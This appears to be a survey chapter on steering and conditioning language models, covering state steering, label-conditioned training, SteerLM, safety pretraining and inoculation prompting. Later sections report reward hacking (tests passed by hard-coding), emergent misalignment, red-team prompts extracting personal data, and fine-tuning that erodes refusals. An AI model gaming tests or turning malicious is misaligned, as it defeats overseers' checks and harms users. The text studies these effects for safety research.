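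Users can also change the state without any training. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) computed the difference between a model's states after opposite instructions, as with persona vectors, and added it to the state once, just before the reply. When they added the difference between "Use French" and "Write in English", RWKV responded in French to a request for a story about dogs. With the difference between hate and love, it wrote about sullen dogs with scorched fur. A single addition may be enough here because after one French sentence, the next is likely to be French whatever remains of the vector.

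The researchers also tested steering more systematically, by measuring how it changed the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. Adding vectors to Mamba's layer outputs changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer, and had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. Steering the state as well increased the effect only slightly, perhaps because changing the layer outputs already changes the state.

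Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, investigated what a recurrent state contains, using a method that translates internal values into the words a model is disposed to produce. They gave Mamba-2 a question about which US state the Space Needle is in. The question never mentions Seattle, but "Seattle" remained readable in the recurrent state from the landmark's name to the end of the question. In the residual stream, it disappeared for part of that time.

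Editing the residual stream and the state together pushed the models from one concept towards another, for instance from Canada to Brazil. The new concept was among the five most probable next tokens in 426 of 446 cases for Mamba-1, 333 of 335 for Mamba-2 and 677 of 728 for Mamba-3. Editing the state alone also worked to some extent.

Getting the models to use the new concept was much harder. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about the scientist's first name, the answer should be "Isaac", but the models often wrote "Newton". On 90 questions of this type, editing only Mamba-3's state produced the right new answer 16 times, and editing both the state and the residual stream never did. The models were weak at these questions even without edits, and the unedited Mamba-3 got only 27 of the 90 original answers right.

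## From 2022: Conditioning on labels for quality and behaviour

Labels can judge a text, for example as offensive, badly translated or unhelpful, as well as describe it neutrally, as "horror" and "polite" do. A developer can then train a model on both good and bad text, each with its label, and request only "good" text when the model generates. The loss is the same as for any other conditional language model, but the developer usually sets the label once for everybody, because most users want good text.

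### A verdict on every sentence

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied such labels from the start of training. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) on 3.32 billion tokens of web text or Python code. A program scored every sentence or line of code and put a "good" token in front of it if the score passed a threshold and a "bad" token otherwise. Labelling each sentence worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, which is how CTRL's control codes work.

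There were three tasks, each with its own scoring program:

- Avoiding offensive language. A classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.
- Avoiding personal information. A detector counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and the like per character.
- Following the standard style guide for Python. A checker counted violations per character.

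The labels are part of the text, so the model learns to predict them too. After an insult, it would be likely to generate another "bad" token, which would make more insults likely. The researchers therefore set the probability of "bad" to zero during generation. They also left 1% of sentences unmarked, for much the same reason that Sennrich and colleagues had marked only some of their subtitles.

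They compared this method, conditional training, with four other ways of using the same scores:

| Method | Treatment of text with a bad score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Keep it behind a "bad" token | Large improvement on all three tasks at little cost to general ability |
| Filtering | Drop the worst documents and repeat the rest | Best on Python style, but the largest loss of general ability on two tasks |
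| Unlikelihood training | Lower the probability of its words | Large improvement on offensive language, slight on the other two |
| Reward-weighted regression | Give it less weight in the loss | Slight improvement |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, but relative to the score the model expected | Slight improvement |

General ability here means how closely a model's word probabilities matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model. The ranking was different on some direct tests. Conditional training slightly beat ordinary training at predicting the last word of a passage. On programming problems, only filtering matched ordinary training, and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

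In 4,096 samples from each model, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. The classifier that scored these samples had also labelled the training data, so the test is circular in the same way as the film-review tests of 2017. The threshold was strict, and any sentence scoring above 0.00056 counted as bad. The average score of samples requested as "good" was therefore still above the threshold, probably because a few very offensive samples raised the average.

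A "good" label is also only one piece of evidence about what comes next, and the user's prompt is another. Korbak and colleagues had an OpenAI model write prompts designed to provoke bad output, over ten rounds, with the most successful earlier prompts as examples. The worst insult it found led to replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditional one. But for personal information, the worst prompt found for the conditional model, a list of five email addresses, produced 0.058 items per character, or one every 17 characters, while the worst found for the ordinary model produced only 0.036. After five addresses, a sixth is so likely that the label can hardly prevent it, much as "You foolish boy" overrode the polite token in German. On average over all the prompts, the conditional model still leaked much less personal information.

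### Labelling early or late

Developers normally train a model on unlabelled text first and correct its behaviour afterwards. To imitate this, Korbak and colleagues trained models on unlabelled text for the first 50% or 90% of the data and on labelled text for the rest. By the end of training, the model with labels throughout produced 0.0013 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for the switch at 50% and 0.0023 for the switch at 90%. After ten rounds of attack, it leaked as much as a model switched late did after one round.

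The comparison keeps the total amount of training fixed, so a later switch also means fewer labelled tokens (300 million instead of 3.32 billion in the extreme case). This means it can't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of having more labels. In ordinary practice, developers typically devote an even smaller share of training to corrections, far less than 10%.

### Labelling a model's own output

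*Quark*, a method for changing a model that has already been trained, takes its labels from the model's own writing. In each round, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, had GPT-2 continue a set of prompts and scored the results with a reward function, such as an automatic toxicity rating. They sorted all the outputs so far into five equal groups and gave each group its own label $r_1$ to $r_5$. The model then trained on all five groups to maximise

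$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)$$

The first term is the usual conditional objective for output $y$, prompt $x$ and label $r_k$. The second penalises the model for differing from the original model $p_0$, where KL measures the difference between two sets of word probabilities. For the next round, the model generated new continuations conditioned on the best label, $r_5$.

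The main test used 10,000 harmless-looking prompts with 25 continuations each. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the prompts, compared with 3.5% for *Quark* and 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Quark* raised perplexity, measured with a larger model, from 11.3 to 12.5. The best earlier method that changes word scores during generation had a toxicity rate of 12.8% and a perplexity of 32.4. The same function provided the training reward and the toxicity scores in the test, but human judges also found *Quark*'s text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%.

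Changing the sentiment of a text halfway through was harder. *Quark* continued negative prompts positively 46.6% of the time, compared with 18.9% for CTRL and 0% for GPT-2.

Conditional training had failed to curb repetition in See and colleagues' chatbot because the training data lacked repetitive examples. GPT-2 repeats itself constantly when it always picks the most probable word, so its own output contains the examples needed. *Quark* raised GPT-2's diversity score from 0.04 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlikelihood training, which penalises repeated words directly, raised it to 0.61, and the two methods together raised it to 0.67. Human ratings of overall quality rose from 1.96 to 2.77 with *Quark*, 3.00 with unlikelihood training and 3.87 with both.

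Lu and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time:

| Source of new outputs | Groups used in training | Prompts with a toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, best label | All five | 3.5% | 12.7 |
| Current model, best label | Best only | 1.4% | 21.9 |
| Original model | All five | 18.3% | 12.5 |
| Current model, no labels | Best only | 14.6% | 14.2 |

Training on the best group alone gave the least toxic text, but the text became odd and monotonous, and its share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The second and fourth rows are hard to reconcile because their toxicity differs tenfold. A label that never varies carries no information, so the two procedures should behave almost alike. The table is therefore weak evidence on whether labelling works better than discarding the worse outputs.

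### Quality as a setting

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies, a reward model learns their preferences, and training pushes the chatbot towards replies with a high reward. The reward combines helpfulness, humour and other qualities into one number, which the user can't adjust afterwards. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps these qualities separate as written settings in the prompt, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

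One model learned to predict volunteers' ratings of 48,800 conversations on seven attributes, converted to a scale from 0 to 9. It then re-rated these conversations, which evened out differences between strict and lenient raters, and rated 348,600 others that had no such labels. A second model, with 43 billion weights, learned to write each reply from the prompt and the reply's ratings. Finally, the second model wrote new replies with quality set to 9, the first model rated them, and the second trained on the results. This last step is close to one round of *Quark*.

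GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 80 questions with those of ChatGPT 3.5. The model scored 79.7% of ChatGPT's total when fine-tuned without ratings, and 96.2% when human ratings were added to the same data. A further rise to 102.7% came partly from replacing the human ratings with predicted ones, and the new replies contributed only the last half point of the final 104.2%. GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, and the model's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's. Twelve human judges also tended to prefer *SteerLM*, with an estimated win rate of 59%, but the uncertainty ranges of the two models' ratings overlapped widely.

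The settings had uneven effects. With humour set to 9, the model told a joke when asked for one, but at 6 or lower it replied that it didn't know any. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9. On 100 prompts chosen to provoke bad replies, average toxicity rose only from 0.063 at setting 0 to 0.104 at setting 9, probably because the rated conversations contained little that was more toxic.

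*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method does not ensure that replies match the requested ratings. Its revised version samples several replies and trains the model towards those that a reward model scores as a better match. An outside re-implementation of *SteerLM* in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) drifted far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity, though its training data and procedure differed from the original's. The format was still in use in 2026, when *Steerable by Design* fine-tuned a model on 361,018 conversations with *SteerLM*-style attribute lists to compare it with a model that learns its control signals from the replies themselves.

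Translation offers a cleaner test of quality labels because people disagree less about what makes a translation good. In *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023) scored 295.8 million English–German sentence pairs with an automatic metric and divided them into ten equal groups, so no label was rare. They then added the group's number to the English sentence, where Sennrich and colleagues had put the politeness token. Requesting group 9 lowered the error score given by professional human evaluators from 1.81 to 1.43. Generating 1,024 candidates and using the automatic metric to choose one took far more computation and gave a score of 1.50.

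Given label 0, which requests a bad translation, the model translated "Needless to say, it was chaos" as *Es war ein sehr schöner Tag* ("It was a very nice day"). In a sentence about vaccine doses, it changed "the country" to Turkey. Both outputs are fluent German that doesn't match the English, like many faulty pairs in data collected from the web. The lowest-quality label therefore seems to have taught the model more about mismatched pairs than about clumsy German.

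### Requests beyond the training range

A model learns what a label means only from the texts that carry it. Suppose the quality scores of a model's outputs follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best fifth average 64. If each output is labelled with its fifth and a model trained on them learns the labels perfectly, its outputs will average 64 when it is given the top label, even though some of its training examples scored 80.

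A narrower label would raise the average but leave fewer examples. The best 0.8% of outputs average 77, but there are only eight of them in every 1,000. *Quark*'s loop avoids this shortage. If the model generates new outputs at the level of the best fifth, the best fifth of those corresponds to the best 4% of the original outputs, with an average of about 72. One more round reaches the level of the best 0.8%, with as many examples as the developer wants to generate. The real method improves more slowly because it keeps old outputs in the pool and penalises drift. The fresh outputs still matter a great deal, since toxicity stayed far higher when Lu and colleagues sampled only from the original model.

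Even the idealised loop only turns the original model's rare outputs into common ones. It also depends on the scoring program rating those outputs correctly, and a program is most likely to misrate text unlike any it has rated before.

If a user requests quality 12 on a scale that ends at 9, a table of embeddings has no entry for it. A model that reads its settings as text will accept 12 as input, but no training example had that label, so the model might treat it like 9, or like 1.

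A label supplied as a number on a continuous scale, like the star ratings in Lipton and colleagues' beer-review network, can be set beyond its training range. In the earlier example, "great" had a score of 1.0 and "awful" had 0.5. If a rating $r$ adds $r$ to the first score and subtracts $r$ from the second, "great" has a probability of 92% at $r = 1$, the most positive rating in training, 98.9% at $r = 2$, and more than 99.99% at $r = 5$. Ratings above the training range make the network exaggerate whatever distinguished good reviews from bad ones, so it will write "great" at every opportunity, which does not make the review better.

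### Keep the bad text or remove it

The simplest argument for keeping bad text in the training data is that most of it is also useful. A rude forum post can contain correct grammar and a correct fact, and filtering out the post discards both. A model trained on both good and bad text can also learn to tell them apart. The argument for removing bad text is that a model that has learned to write insults under the label "bad" can still write them for anyone who sets that label.

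On quality alone, the evidence for labels is mixed. In Tomani and colleagues' translation experiments, the ordinary model scored 85.8 on COMET, an automatic measure of quality. Adding labels to all the data raised the score to 87.1, while removing the worse half of the data, without labels, raised it to 87.0. Adding labels to the filtered data gave 87.3, so the two methods can be combined, but neither has much advantage over the other. *SteerLM*'s designers credit its success partly to learning from poor replies. Yet conditional fine-tuning on only the 3,400 replies with the top quality rating raised the score from 96.2% to 98.1%.

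For safety, removal did worse in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights on web text that a classifier had rated for harm from 0 to 5. After standard safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which often weakens safety training, and measured how many harmful requests succeeded. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above it.

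| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text rewritten with context and warnings | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus essays explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus a warning tag inside harmful text | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is small enough that repeating the training might reverse it, but it doesn't support using filtering alone. Most of the later gain came from new text showing a better response, which neither a label nor a filter provides.

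The warning tag also works differently from Korbak and colleagues' "bad" token. It appears at random places throughout a harmful passage, taking up 5% of the positions, and never in safe text. During generation, a modified beam search uses the tag to filter candidates rather than as a control input. It computes the tag's probability as the next token after each candidate and discards the half of the candidates where that probability is highest. In terms of Bayes' rule, the search chooses words using the model's estimate of $p(c \mid w)$, the probability of the label given the text.

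When the tag was added only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded. This is consistent with Korbak and colleagues' finding that early labels work better. However, the late-tagged model had ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap may come from the rewritten text and refusals it was not trained on.

None of this answers the argument about access. Anyone who controls the generation program could reverse Maini and colleagues' search and keep the candidates for which the tag is most probable. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that users can ask *SteerLM* for toxic or violent replies, which they consider legitimate for game characters and safety tests, and suggest locking some settings for users without an acceptable purpose. Lu and colleagues propose deleting the embeddings of the bad labels before releasing a model. This removes an easy way to request toxic text, but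 most of what the model learned about such text is in the shared weights, and they say the deletion would not fully prevent it.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also focuses on adding text. It mixes synthetic documents into the usual training data, without necessarily filtering that data for safety, and reports a marginal effect on general abilities.

### Instructions that explain a trait away

Fine-tuning data can teach a useful skill together with an unwanted habit. Inoculation prompting begins each training example with an instruction to show the habit, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both when answering unrelated questions. When each training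 example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. An instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

The loss explains why this can work. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the push towards Spanish (1 minus that probability) is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. The instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training puts little pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Models trained with web addresses throughout had done worse when the addresses were missing, and inoculation makes use of the same dependence on a label.

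A more serious application is reducing emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, also becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated this wider effect for three datasets, one of which contained only eccentric tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code. An instruction of similar length and wording that didn't mention the fault didn't reduce the wider effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

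Tan and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on the model's associations. They first taught a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was much weaker than the direct instruction about capitals. They don't explain this difference.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, report that the method reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings with little loss of the wanted skill. In one setting, the data contained programs that passed the given tests without solving the problem, and they added an instruction to "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". Instructions that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning also inoculated better. This makes the method harder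 to use for harmful traits, because a safety-trained model may refuse the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its instructions often failed to elicit the harmful behaviour, and picked the best of ten rewordings, which told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

The unwanted trait does not disappear. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still gave malicious answers in rare cases, and a system prompt that merely mentioned the security of the model's code could bring the behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1 with insecure code and found misbehaviour under various system prompts, some of them harmless. A test without a system prompt can therefore miss misbehaviour that appears when a customer adds one.

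Inoculation can also suppress the skill the developer wanted. The model may tie everything it learned to the presence of the instruction, so that the useful trait fades along with the bad one when the instruction is gone. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* investigated this in seven set-ups and tried varying the wording of the instruction during training, which makes any one wording a less reliable cue. This restored more of both the wanted and the unwanted trait in ordinary use.
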